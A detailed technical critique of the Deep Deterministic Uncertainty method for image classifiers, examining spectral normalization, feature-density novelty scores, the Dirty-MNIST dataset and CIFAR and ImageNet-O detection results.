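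They tested this on Wide ResNets by measuring how often the branch's output changed by less than the low-frequency distance between two inputs. When it did, the branch could not have cancelled that distance. The table gives the average share of cases that passed this test, in whichever block had the lowest share.

| Training data | Limit 0.9 | Limit 3 | No spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
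| MNIST | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network seems to preserve broad differences more reliably than the theorem can explain. Low frequencies dominated the differences for 66% to 86% of the original images, depending on the data set, but for as few as 18% after the first block. Smith and colleagues suggest that the dominance condition is stricter than necessary, which fits these results.

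On CIFAR-10, however, networks without spectral normalization passed just as often, so preserving low frequencies can't explain any benefit of spectral normalization there. The test is also lenient, since a branch that cancels 99% of the low-frequency distance still passes. The tests used images from the training data sets, while feature collapse concerns the distance between familiar and novel images.

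Smith and colleagues also searched for pairs of images that violate the expected behaviour. With a limit of 0.9, they moved CIFAR-10 images by about 4.5 units in pixel space while the features moved by 0.9. When they allowed only low-frequency changes, the features moved even less, by 0.6, although the theory predicts that such changes move them more. They then enforced the theorem's condition by adding filters after every block to remove high frequencies. Low-frequency changes now moved the features as predicted, but the filters greatly reduced accuracy.

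Another gap is that the frequency argument covers the last feature map, while DDU fits its Gaussians after the network has averaged each channel of that map. In Wide-ResNet-28-10, the map has 640 channels of 8×8 values, which become 640 averages. Two maps with the same averages but different spatial patterns therefore give DDU identical features.

### Pixel distance as a measure of novelty

Even a network that preserved distances perfectly might not produce a good novelty score. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that a bi-Lipschitz bound depends on how distance is measured, and that a suitable measure is hard to find for high-dimensional data such as images. With spectral normalization, the measure is the Euclidean distance between pixel values.

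This distance often doesn't match a person's judgement of how similar two images are. Suppose a white vertical stroke is 20 pixels long and one pixel wide. Moving it one pixel sideways changes 40 pixels by 1 each, a distance of √40, or about 6.3. If five white pixels close the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9, the distance is √5, or about 2.2. Shifting the stroke keeps its meaning but produces a distance almost three times as large as changing the digit.

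Useful features must ignore some changes in the input and keep others, and the bound does not specify which. Using the raw pixels as features preserves every distance exactly, so K_L and K_U both equal 1. If preserving pixel distance were sufficient, there would be no reason to train a network before fitting the Gaussians.

Postels and colleagues contrast distance preservation with methods that make the features retain more information about the image, for instance by training another network to reconstruct the image from them. These methods don't require choosing a distance between inputs, but they need an extra training task or a special architecture.

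### Why some networks must rank the novel input lower

The theoretical case for keeping softmax entropy out of the novelty score is stronger. It rests on Mukhoti and colleagues' proof about ensembles, introduced earlier. The full statement, Proposition 5.2, also covers inputs whose predictive entropies are only roughly equal. Let H be an ensemble's predictive entropy, I its mutual information and h the softmax entropy of one network. Suppose that I(x₁) exceeds I(x₂) by more than δ, and that H(x₁) and H(x₂) differ by at most ε. Then there are networks, with a total probability above zero, for which

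h(x₁) < h(x₂) − (δ − ε).

If δ is at least as large as ε, these networks give the input with more epistemic uncertainty the lower softmax entropy.

The proof uses the fact that the average of h over the networks equals H − I. Going from x₂ to x₁, H rises by at most ε and I rises by more than δ, so the average of h falls by more than δ − ε. The average can fall by that much only if h falls by more than δ − ε for at least one network.

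The networks that get the order wrong can be a minority. Suppose ten networks all give an ambiguous digit probabilities of 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 9. For a shoe, eight of them give 0.5 and 0.5, and two give a 4 a probability of almost 1. The average prediction is 0.6 and 0.4 for both inputs, so both have a predictive entropy of 0.67 nats, but the mutual information is zero for the digit and 0.12 nats for the shoe. Eight of the networks rank the inputs correctly, with a softmax entropy of 0.69 nats for the shoe and 0.67 nats for the digit. The other two get the order wrong because their softmax entropy for the shoe is almost zero.

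How often this happens is therefore an empirical question. Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, which were novel to all the networks. The distribution of softmax entropies varied considerably between networks. For individual images, the entropies almost always varied more than a simple statistical model predicted from the ensemble's average output and mutual information. At least on these images, erratic entropy does not seem confined to a few unusual networks.

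The proposition also requires the two inputs to have similar predictive entropy. A clear, familiar digit has a predictive entropy near zero and a shoe usually has a higher one, so the proposition usually doesn't apply to that pair.

### Why the Gaussians should not supply the class probabilities

Proposition 5.3 concerns the opposite shortcut, which is to drop the softmax layer and use the Gaussians for both scores. For features z and label y, the log-likelihood of a mixture with one Gaussian per class has two parts:

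log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z).

The first part measures how well the mixture predicts labels, and the second measures how well it describes where the features lie. GDA maximizes the total, but in general this does not maximize either part. A softmax layer is trained only to predict labels, and it is well calibrated if it reaches the best possible value of that objective. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that a mixture fitted as a density does not necessarily give calibrated class probabilities.

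They illustrate this with three classes of two-dimensional points, where 4% of the points have wrong labels. They fit Gaussians with three different objectives and measure the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Objective | Loss on labels | Loss on features |
|---|---|---|
| Predict labels | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| Labels and features together (GDA) | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Describe features only | not defined | 4.707 |

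GDA describes the features almost as well as the best of these fits, but its loss on the labels is about 21% higher than that of Gaussians fitted only to predict labels. At one ambiguous point, GDA gives very low entropy, while the label-fitted version gives high entropy.

The conflict arises only when the features of each class don't follow a Gaussian. If they did, and there were enough data, GDA would recover the true distribution and both parts would be optimal, even for overlapping classes. Here the wrong labels place stray points from each class among the other classes, so a single Gaussian no longer fits each class. Real features are also unlikely to be exactly Gaussian.

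Mukhoti and colleagues also compared class probabilities from the softmax and the Gaussians on CIFAR-10, using Wide-ResNet-28-10 with spectral normalization and averaging over 25 runs. Softmax had an accuracy of 95.97% and an ECE of 2.23%. The Gaussians had almost the same accuracy, 95.88%, but a higher ECE, 4.12%. The results were nearly identical without spectral normalization, with an ECE of 2.29% for softmax and 4.13% for the Gaussians.

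The Gaussians' ECE of 4.12% equals their error rate (100 − 95.88). A classifier that is 100% confident on every image would also have an ECE equal to its error rate, so the Gaussians probably gave nearly every image a probability close to 1 for a single class. Small differences in fit add up over 640 features. If one class fits an image better by an average of 0.05 nats per feature, its log density is higher by 32, and the odds in its favor are about 80 trillion to one. Entropy computed from such probabilities would be close to zero even for an ambiguous image.

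The experiment therefore supports using softmax for ambiguity, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the conflict between the two objectives and how much comes from other errors that add up over hundreds of features. Both ECE figures are apparently from before temperature scaling, which lowers the softmax figure to 0.85% and might improve the Gaussian probabilities too.

### From density to epistemic uncertainty

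Theory supports using two separate scores, but it does not prove that feature density measures epistemic uncertainty. Propositions 5.2 and 5.3 show what can go wrong with a single score, but neither proves that novel inputs will have low density. Mukhoti and colleagues describe density as a proxy that depends on assumptions about the feature space.

Preserving distances would not be enough to justify those assumptions. Suppose half of the 7s in a training set have a crossbar and half do not, and one feature is close to 10 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The fitted Gaussian peaks at 5, where there are no training images. A novel input with a value of 5 is far from every training image on this feature, yet the Gaussian gives it a higher density than any real 7.

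Density also does not measure the amount of training data. The total probability under the Gaussians is always one, so the density hardly changes if the features stay fixed and the training set doubles with more images of the same kind. Epistemic uncertainty should fall, because the network has twice as much evidence. If the added images instead belong to new classes far away in feature space, the priors of the old classes halve and their log densities drop by 0.69, although the network has just as much evidence about them as before.

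Neither effect would change the ranking of shoes and ordinary digits much within one trained network, since digits and shoes near the old classes would shift by about the same amount. But the effects make it unsafe to read a density as an amount of epistemic uncertainty.

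## The Dirty-MNIST experiments on ambiguous and unfamiliar digits

Theory does not establish whether novel inputs get a low density in practice, and ordinary benchmarks contain too few ambiguous images to check how ambiguity affects the scores. In their 2021 preprint, Mukhoti and colleagues therefore trained networks on digits whose ambiguity they controlled. Their dataset, Dirty-MNIST, combines equal parts of MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 scans of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, a collection they generated of digits with several plausible labels. Pictures of clothing serve as the novel inputs. If the two scores work as intended, clear and ambiguous digits should both have high density, only the ambiguous ones should have high entropy, and clothing should have low density.

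### Blending digits and sampling their labels

Mukhoti and colleagues made ambiguous digits by blending digits inside a variational autoencoder. This network has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Training encourages similar codes to produce similar images, so a code halfway between those of a 4 and a 9 tends to produce a single figure, perhaps one with a loop that doesn't quite close. Averaging the pixels of the 4 and the 9 would instead overlay one digit on the other, and the result wouldn't look handwritten.

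The authors' notebook, *Synthesizing an ambiguous version of MNIST step-by-step*, contains the code. The autoencoder compresses each 784-pixel image into a code of 32 numbers. The script picks two to four training images of different digits (the paper mentions only two) and mixes their codes with random weights that add up to one. The authors also tried decoding random codes but found the blends looked better.

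An ensemble of five LeNets (small convolutional networks) trained on ordinary MNIST then scored each blend. The script kept a blend only if the ensemble's mutual information was at most 0.05 nats and its predictive entropy at least 0.05 nats. The upper limit on mutual information removes images on which the networks disagree, which the authors took as a sign that an image was not a proper digit. The minimum on entropy removes clear digits.

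About 4.2 million blends passed, but most were barely ambiguous. Only about 17,100, or 0.4%, had an entropy above 0.69 nats, the value for an even split between two digits. The script therefore favoured high-entropy blends when selecting 6,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing. Many of the selected images are still only mildly ambiguous. In the test selection, about a quarter have an entropy above 0.73 nats, while 43% are below 0.34 nats, roughly the value for a split of 0.89 to 0.11 between two digits. For 17% of the test images, the ensemble gave a single digit a probability of about 97% or more.

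Each image then received ten labels, drawn at random from the ensemble's average probabilities. An image with probabilities of 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 9 would typically get six 4s and four 9s. When one digit has a probability of 0.97, all ten labels agree about 74% of the time. Each label counts as a separate training example, so 6,000 images become 60,000 examples, as many as MNIST has. The software also adds slight noise to every image so that active-learning methods can't gain an advantage by discarding duplicates, according to its PyPI download page, *DDU's Dirty-MNIST*.

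Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the five LeNets after this step and trained new networks on Dirty-MNIST, but the labels still come from the LeNets. A new network that fits these labels perfectly reproduces the LeNets' uncertainty about each image, which may differ from a person's. The procedure includes no human check.

### Results for three networks

The novel inputs came from *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of fashion products in ten categories. Its images have the same size and format as those in MNIST, so a network trained on digits can process them without changes.

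Mukhoti and colleagues compared a LeNet, a VGG-16 (a deeper convolutional network without residual connections) and the DDU version of a ResNet-18. They computed the AUROC with the clothing pictures as the novel inputs and all Dirty-MNIST digits, clear and ambiguous, as the familiar ones.

| Network | Residual connections | Spectral normalization | ECE | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
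|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | no | no | 2.22% | 84.23% | 71.41% |
| VGG-16 | no | no | 2.11% | 84.04% | 89.01% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | yes | 2.34% | 83.01% | 99.91% |

With the ResNet-18, density ranked a clothing picture and a digit in the wrong order in about one pair in 1,100. The error rate was about one in nine with the VGG-16 and more than one in four with the LeNet. Softmax entropy got roughly one pair in six wrong with all three networks.

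The density AUROC is an average over clear and ambiguous digits, which each make up half of Dirty-MNIST. Even if every ranking error involved an ambiguous digit, density would still rank clothing as more novel than ambiguous digits 99.8% of the time. So once a network has trained on ambiguous digits, their ambiguity hardly affects the novelty score. This is the experiment's clearest evidence for separating the two uncertainties.

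The same calculation for softmax entropy gives a much wider range. If the ResNet-18's entropy ranked all clothing above all clear digits, its AUROC against ambiguous digits alone would be only 66%. This figure assumes the test set described in the paper, which has 20,000 images, half of them ambiguous. The version on PyPI has 70,000 test images, of which 60,000 are ambiguous, and with it the AUROC against ambiguous digits would be at least 80%. The paper gives no entropy AUROC for clear digits alone, so it is unclear how much of the 17% error rate comes from ambiguity.

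The evidence that entropy measures ambiguity is less direct. Mukhoti and colleagues show histograms in which clear digits mostly have low entropy and the most ambiguous ones have high entropy, and they report ECE as a summary. All three networks have an ECE between 2.1% and 2.4%, so DDU's changes to the network have little effect on calibration. But a network can be well calibrated without telling clear digits from ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues could have run a stricter test by comparing the new network's probabilities for each image with the probabilities from which they drew that image's labels.

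### Why the comparison cannot isolate spectral normalization

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that density works only with a suitably regularized network, and they attribute the poorer results of the LeNet and VGG-16 to feature collapse. But the ResNet-18 differs from the other two in depth and activation function, and it also has residual connections, spectral normalization and averaging in the shortcuts. The comparison doesn't include a ResNet-18 without spectral normalization or a VGG-16 with it, so any of these differences, or a combination, could explain the rise from 89.01% to 99.91%.

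In theory, spectral normalization may have contributed little, because the limit of 3 used in these runs doesn't guarantee that the network preserves distances, and batch normalization can almost completely cancel the limit's effect. Training an ordinary ResNet-18 on the same data would have shown how much spectral normalization matters for Dirty-MNIST.

The VGG-16 result also doesn't fit the claim that density fails without regularization. Its density scored 89.01%, five points above its softmax entropy. Only the LeNet's density did worse than its entropy. Neither network has residual connections or spectral normalization, yet their density scores differ by almost 18 points, so some other property of a network must matter a great deal.

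A low AUROC doesn't prove feature collapse either. A shoe can have very different features from a digit and still get a similar density, for instance if a Gaussian fits poorly and covers empty space. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that densities can overlap for other reasons. They argue instead that the ResNet-18's densities don't overlap, so no collapse can have occurred. But an AUROC of 99.91% means that the two sets of densities do overlap slightly, although any collapse must have affected very few images.

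The table gives one value per network, without a margin of error. For their main benchmarks, Mukhoti and colleagues averaged 25 runs. A one-point difference in entropy AUROC could easily be due to chance, but the gaps in density AUROC are unlikely to be.

### Images missing from the test

Filtering on mutual information makes the ambiguous digits in Dirty-MNIST easy to interpret, but it also removes the hardest cases, which are both ambiguous and unfamiliar. For example, networks might disagree strongly about whether an unusual symbol is a 4 or a 9. The experiment therefore can't show how the two scores behave on such images. If an image like this had low feature density, DDU's decision rule would not report its ambiguity.

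The filter lets through images on which the networks mildly disagree. Suppose three of the five LeNets give an image a probability of 0.65 of being a 4 and 0.35 of being a 9, and the other two give the reverse. The mutual information is about 0.044 nats, so the image passes even though the networks disagree about which digit is more likely.

The ambiguous digits in this experiment are also familiar, because the networks trained on thousands of them. They may be unfamiliar to a network trained only on clear digits. The Hugging Face description of a later dataset of ambiguous digits therefore recommends training on a mixture of clear and ambiguous images. Otherwise, according to the description, the ambiguous test images cause both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Dirty-MNIST shows that DDU can recognize a kind of ambiguity it has already seen, but doesn't show how DDU treats ambiguous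 digits when they have been carefully removed from its training data.

Some of the test images are probably also too similar to the training images. The blends for the test set come from MNIST's training images, so they contain no new handwriting. The selection step could also pick the same blend more than once, and it divided the picks between training and test. Only 26 blends in the notebook had an entropy above 1.4 nats, yet its test selection has about 156 entries in that range, and the training selection drew from the same 26. A network evaluated on these selections would have seen many of the most ambiguous test images during training, apart from the added noise. This inflates their density and makes them easier to separate from clothing. The effect is most severe for a small part of the test set, so it can't explain the whole result.

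Generated digits may also differ from scanned ones in ways unrelated to ambiguity. Autoencoders often produce slightly blurred images. The notebook adjusts the brightness of the generated digits to match MNIST, but a small difference remains. About 7.4% of MNIST's pixels fall in the brightest fortieth of the range, compared with 6.2% for digits that have passed through the autoencoder. In Dirty-MNIST, only generated images have conflicting labels, so a network could learn to spread its probabilities whenever an image looks generated. This would raise the entropy of ambiguous digits even if the network didn't recognize that they were ambiguous.

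Blur can't be the full explanation if entropy also rises with ambiguity among the generated images, as the histograms suggest for the most ambiguous ones. A simple control would be to test the networks on clear digits that have passed through the autoencoder. The notebook produces such images to calibrate the brightness, but Dirty-MNIST doesn't include them. If the networks' entropy on them were low, blur would no longer be a plausible explanation.

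Finally, a coat fills much more of the frame than a pen stroke does, so even average brightness would separate many of the clothing pictures from the digits. Handwritten letters would be a harder test because they share the digits' pen strokes and black background. The 99.91% AUROC on clothing gives little indication of how well density would detect a handwritten B among 8s.

### Training on more data

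Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, while aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same. To check this, Mukhoti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with spectral normalization on increasingly large subsets of Dirty-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then averaged both scores over the test images. They also trained ensembles of five networks on the same data and measured their mutual information.

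| Training data | Images per class (about) | Average softmax entropy | Average log density | Average mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | 120 | 0.74 | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | 240 | 0.66 | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | 1,200 | 0.83 | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.32 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.23 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
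| All of CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.27 | −325 | 0.048 |

Feature density rose with every increase in training data, as expected of a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The two very large values on Dirty-MNIST probably come from singular covariance matrices.

The increase on CIFAR-10 when training on all of the data instead of 20% doesn't have this problem, because both training sets have more images per class than features. But each row comes from a separately trained network, so a change in the scale of the features could also explain the increase of 965. The second network's features would only need to be about 6.6 times smaller. A better comparison would measure how far the density of test images falls below that of training images in the same network.

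Softmax entropy showed no consistent trend, but the paper's "roughly the same" is a generous description. The highest average is 26% above the lowest on Dirty-MNIST and 38% above it on CIFAR-10. A stable average would also be weak evidence, since a score that gave every image 0.7 would be stable without measuring ambiguity.

The networks' average entropies on Dirty-MNIST, between 0.66 and 0.83, are also puzzling. According to the histogram in the notebook, the ambiguous test images have an average label entropy of about 0.5 nats, and clear digits should bring the average for Dirty-MNIST below that. If the networks' entropies are also in nats and refer to the same images, the networks were more uncertain than the labels justified. Training on at most a tenth of the data could explain this, but then the entropy reflects a lack of data as well as ambiguity.

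Mukhoti and colleagues also report a "consistent strong positive correlation" between negative log density and mutual information, of 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Both figures can be reproduced by correlating the averages in the table. For Dirty-MNIST, these are negative log densities of 2.73, 0.79 and almost 0, in units of 10¹⁴, and mutual information values of 0.0476, 0.0447 and 0.0286.

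Each correlation is therefore based on three points. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.81, positive or negative, about 40% of the time, and at least 0.96 about 19% of the time. On Dirty-MNIST, the two measures don't change in proportion to each other. From 1% to 2% of the data, the log density rose by 1.9 × 10¹⁴ while mutual information fell by only 0.003. From 2% to 10%, the log density rose by less than half as much, while mutual information fell by 0.016.

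The correlations also describe averages over whole test sets, so they don't show that density and mutual information agree about individual images. Both could improve with more data and still disagree about which digits are the least familiar. Comparing the two scores as measures of epistemic uncertainty would require calculating their correlation across test images for a single trained network, using thousands of points instead of three.

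## How much spectral normalization helps detect unfamiliar images

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the same network with and without spectral normalization on small colour photographs, alongside their main tests of novelty detection. The Dirty-MNIST experiments don't include this comparison, so they can't show what spectral normalization contributes. The photograph results support the paper's claim that one network can match an ensemble, but give much weaker support to its claim that spectral normalization is crucial.

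### Detection results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The networks learned to classify images from either CIFAR-10, with ten classes such as cats and trucks, or CIFAR-100, with a hundred narrower classes. The novel images came from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. CIFAR-100 images also served as novel images for the networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC in percent for Wide-ResNet-28-10, averaged over 25 runs. Each ensemble had five networks.

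| Training data | Novel images | Softmax entropy | SNGP | DDU density | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.44 | 94.0 | 97.86 | 97.73 | 97.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.39 | 91.13 | 91.34 | 92.13 | 91.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.42 | 89.97 | 91.07 | 90.06 | 90.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.42 | 85.71 | 87.53 | 79.54 | 77.00 |
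| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 81.53 | 78.85 | 83.13 | 82.95 | 82.82 |

In every row, DDU's density matched or beat the ensemble's mutual information and also beat SNGP, though only narrowly when the novel images came from CIFAR-100. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, using density instead of softmax entropy reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 5.6% to about 2.1% when the novel images were house numbers. The reduction was smaller, from 10.6% to 8.7%, when they came from CIFAR-100, whose images look more like the training data.

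Density matched ensembles with other networks too. Mukhoti and colleagues repeated all five comparisons with ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121. Density scored higher than the ensemble's mutual information in all 15 cases, but by less than one point in 13 of them. The ten-point lead over the ensemble in the fourth row of the table is unusual, since the same comparison gave leads of 3.1, 3.6 and 0.1 points with the other three networks.

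Some of the images that count as novel show familiar things. Tiny-ImageNet includes several breeds of cat and dog, and cats and dogs are two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A score would lose points for treating a photograph of a tabby as familiar, even though that is reasonable. So 100% isn't a sensible target, and a half-point difference is weak evidence of which score is more useful.

### Why the lead on ImageNet-O looks so large

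DDU's advantage was most striking with networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The novel images came from ImageNet-O. This time each ensemble had three networks.

| Network | Softmax entropy | DDU density | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.42 | 71.29 | 62.43 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 52.71 | 73.12 | 64.81 |
| VGG-16 | 50.67 | 54.32 | 60.56 |

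ImageNet-O contains only images from outside the 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. High confidence means low softmax entropy, so this selection removed the images that entropy would have caught, which is why entropy does little better than chance with all three networks. Density's 20-point lead with the ResNet-50 is therefore on images where entropy had already failed, and it would probably be much smaller on unfiltered novel images. In the CIFAR experiments, density's largest lead over softmax entropy was ten points, and most leads were between two and four.

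The selection probably hurt the ensembles as well, because networks of the same design tend to make similar mistakes. It may also have hurt density a little, since an image that a network confidently assigns to a familiar class may well have features near that class.

Still, the result is evidence that density carries information that the class probabilities lack. It is more impressive because the covariance matrices are singular at this scale. But an AUROC of 71.29% means that ranking by density gives the wrong order for about 29% of pairs. A system that relied on density to reject images like these would either miss many of them or reject many ordinary photographs.

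For VGG-16, which has no residual connections, feature density detected unfamiliar images less well than an ensemble of VGG-16 networks did. Mukhoti and colleagues take this as support for regularizing features. However, as on Dirty-MNIST, the comparison includes no ResNet without spectral normalization.

### Training the same network without spectral normalization

The CIFAR experiments do include this control. The next table gives the AUROC of feature density without and with spectral normalization, and the change. The last column gives the change in the AUROC of softmax entropy for the same networks.

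| Network and training data | Novel images | Density, without | Density, with | Change in density | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.08 | 97.86 | +1.78 | −0.39 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.94 | 91.34 | +0.40 | +0.63 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 90.62 | 91.07 | +0.45 | +0.65 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.54 | 87.53 | −0.01 | +7.95 |
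| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 78.13 | 83.13 | +5.00 | +1.04 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.25 | 89.62 | +0.37 | +1.78 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.55 | 86.37 | −0.18 | +0.23 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 86.78 | 86.63 | −0.15 | +0.26 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.65 | 75.99 | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 74.32 | 74.06 | −0.26 | +0.16 |

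For the Wide-ResNet, spectral normalization usually helped density. The gain was under half a point in two of the five comparisons and almost exactly zero in another. The two larger gains were on CIFAR-10 with SVHN and CIFAR-100 with Tiny-ImageNet. In the first, spectral normalization reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.9% to 2.1%. In the second, density without spectral normalization scored 78.13%, below the 81.53% for softmax entropy on the same network.

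For VGG-16, spectral normalization made only small differences to detection, improving it in some cases and worsening it in others. Most of these differences were no larger than the paper's margins of error, so they could easily be due to chance.

These modest gains affect the paper's main claim. Without spectral normalization, the Wide-ResNet's density scored 0.3 to 4.7 points lower than the ensemble's mutual information in four of the five comparisons. With spectral normalization, density matched or exceeded the ensemble's score in all five. But the ensemble's networks had no spectral normalization, and the last column of the table suggests that they might have benefited from it too. If so, DDU had a small advantage unrelated to density.

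That column also complicates the explanation that spectral normalization works mainly by preventing feature collapse. If it did, density should have gained the most, but over the five Wide-ResNet comparisons density gained 1.5 points on average and softmax entropy gained 2.0. The explanation could still be right, because the softmax layer uses the same features and could also benefit if they retained more information. But a better density score is not by itself a sign that spectral normalization preserved distances. Batch normalization can cancel most of the limit that spectral normalization puts on each layer, so it is at least as plausible that spectral normalization helps by changing how the network trains. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose slightly, from 80.26% to 80.98%.

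In the comparison between CIFAR-100 and SVHN, either spectral normalization or Gaussian density alone gives most of DDU's improvement, so it is easy to credit the wrong one. DDU scored 87.53% and the ordinary softmax network 77.42%, a difference of about ten points. Softmax entropy from the spectrally normalized network scored 85.37%, so fitting the Gaussians to that network adds only about two points. If the Gaussians are fitted first, adding spectral normalization gives no further gain.

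The ablation may have removed more than spectral normalization. The networks without spectral normalization have exactly the same results as the ordinary softmax baseline in the main comparison, so they are apparently the same networks. DDU also replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU and uses averaging in the shortcuts. If the baseline had neither modification, the changes in the table combine the effects of all three, and the effect of spectral normalization alone could be larger or smaller.

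How one fits the Gaussians matters more than spectral normalization in most of these comparisons. Mukhoti and colleagues compared using a separate covariance matrix for each class with using one shared matrix. After training on CIFAR-10, separate matrices did better by more than eight points with either CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet as the novel set. After training on CIFAR-100, they did better by more than 14 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On SVHN, the shared matrix did better, by 0.6 points after training on CIFAR-10 and by 5.0 after training on CIFAR-100. So even for a fixed network, the best density estimator depends on the novel images, and a user can't know in advance what those will be.

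### Whether residual connections explain the difference

Mukhoti and colleagues say that residual connections provide sensitivity and spectral normalization provides smoothness. Because spectral normalization made a small difference to the Wide-ResNet, they conclude that sensitivity "creates a bigger difference than smoothness", and that "it might be the residual connections" that help the network detect novel images.

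The first half of this reading fits the table. The evidence for residual connections is weaker because it comes from comparing a Wide-ResNet with a VGG-16, and these networks differ in much more than their residual connections. The VGG-16 is also less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 93.63% against 95.98% for the Wide-ResNet.

One way to allow for this is to look at softmax entropy as well. If a lack of residual connections hurts density in particular, the VGG-16 should fall further behind on density than on entropy. On CIFAR-10, without spectral normalization, it trailed by 3.8 to 6.8 points on density and by more, 5.4 to 8.7 points, on entropy. The results for CIFAR-100 and SVHN fit the paper's explanation, since the VGG-16 trailed by 11.9 points on density and by only 0.7 on entropy. With CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the gap was again larger on entropy. So only one comparison in five points to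 a problem specific to density.

The VGG-16's results on CIFAR-10, like those on Dirty-MNIST, contradict the claim that density can't work without regularized features. The network has neither residual connections nor spectral normalization, yet its density beat its softmax entropy by 3.5 to 4.1 points. The Wide-ResNet without spectral normalization gained only 1.6 to 2.2 points from density. On CIFAR-100, however, the VGG-16's density did worse than its entropy. Whether density is worth using therefore depends on the data as well as the network's design.

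DenseNet-121 passes a layer's input on alongside its output instead of adding the two, so the argument about x + r(x) doesn't apply to it directly. DDU still scored 96.21% with it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, slightly above the 95.48% for ResNet-110. Shortcuts may be useful because they carry information past each layer, whether or not the network adds them to the layer's output as the theory assumes.

Another experiment shows that having both residual connections and spectral normalization is not enough to produce the best features. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted DDU's Gaussians to the features of a Wide-ResNet trained as part of SNGP, which uses both. This network therefore differed from DDU's own mainly in the output layer used during training.

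| Training data | Novel images | Density, SNGP features | Density, DDU | Density, softmax network without spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.47 | 97.86 | 96.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.97 | 91.34 | 90.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 90.3 | 91.07 | 90.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.34 | 87.53 | 87.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 79.62 | 83.13 | 78.13 |

The SNGP features did worse than DDU's in all five rows, and in three of them they also did worse than the features of a softmax network without spectral normalization. How the network learned to classify seems to matter about as much for density-based detection as spectral normalization does.

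### Changing the strength of the normalization

An ablation compares only two settings. If spectral normalization improves novelty detection by preserving distances, detection should also change steadily as the limit on each layer is tightened or loosened. Postels and colleagues looked for this trend in several methods, including DDU.

They trained small fully connected networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units each, on MNIST. They varied the strength of the regularization and measured the AUROC for distinguishing MNIST digits from clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST and handwritten characters in Omniglot. For methods that limit how far a network can stretch distances, such as spectral normalization, they found no evidence of a correlation between regularization strength and novelty detection. They did find one for their own method, MIR, which trains the network to reconstruct its input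 and then fits Gaussians to the features. Because the experiment could show a correlation for MIR, the lack of one for spectral normalization is more informative.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty also reports a Pearson correlation of −0.30 for DDU, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a Spearman correlation of −0.43, which uses only their ranks. Both describe how well DDU's uncertainty ranked wrong answers above right ones on rotated digits. This is a different task from detecting novel images, because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly or a familiar one wrongly.

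The meaning of the minus sign is unclear. The paper labels the coefficients as correlations with regularization strength, which would mean that stronger normalization went with slightly worse error ranking. But according to its plot captions, a larger setting means weaker regularization for SNGP, which uses the same normalization. If the coefficients use that setting, stronger normalization went with slightly better error ranking.

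The paper's formulas don't resolve this. One formula divides the weights by c · σ, where c is the setting and σ is the largest singular value, so a larger c shrinks the weights more. But according to the accompanying text, normalization sets the largest singular value to c, so a larger c lets the layer stretch more.

Either way, the relationship is weak. A Pearson correlation of −0.30 means a straight line accounts for 9% of the variation. Postels and colleagues tried eleven values between 1 and 15 when searching for DDU's best setting on MNIST. If the coefficients rest on one average for each of these values, unrelated numbers would produce correlations at least as strong as those reported about 37% of the time for Pearson and about 19% of the time for Spearman.

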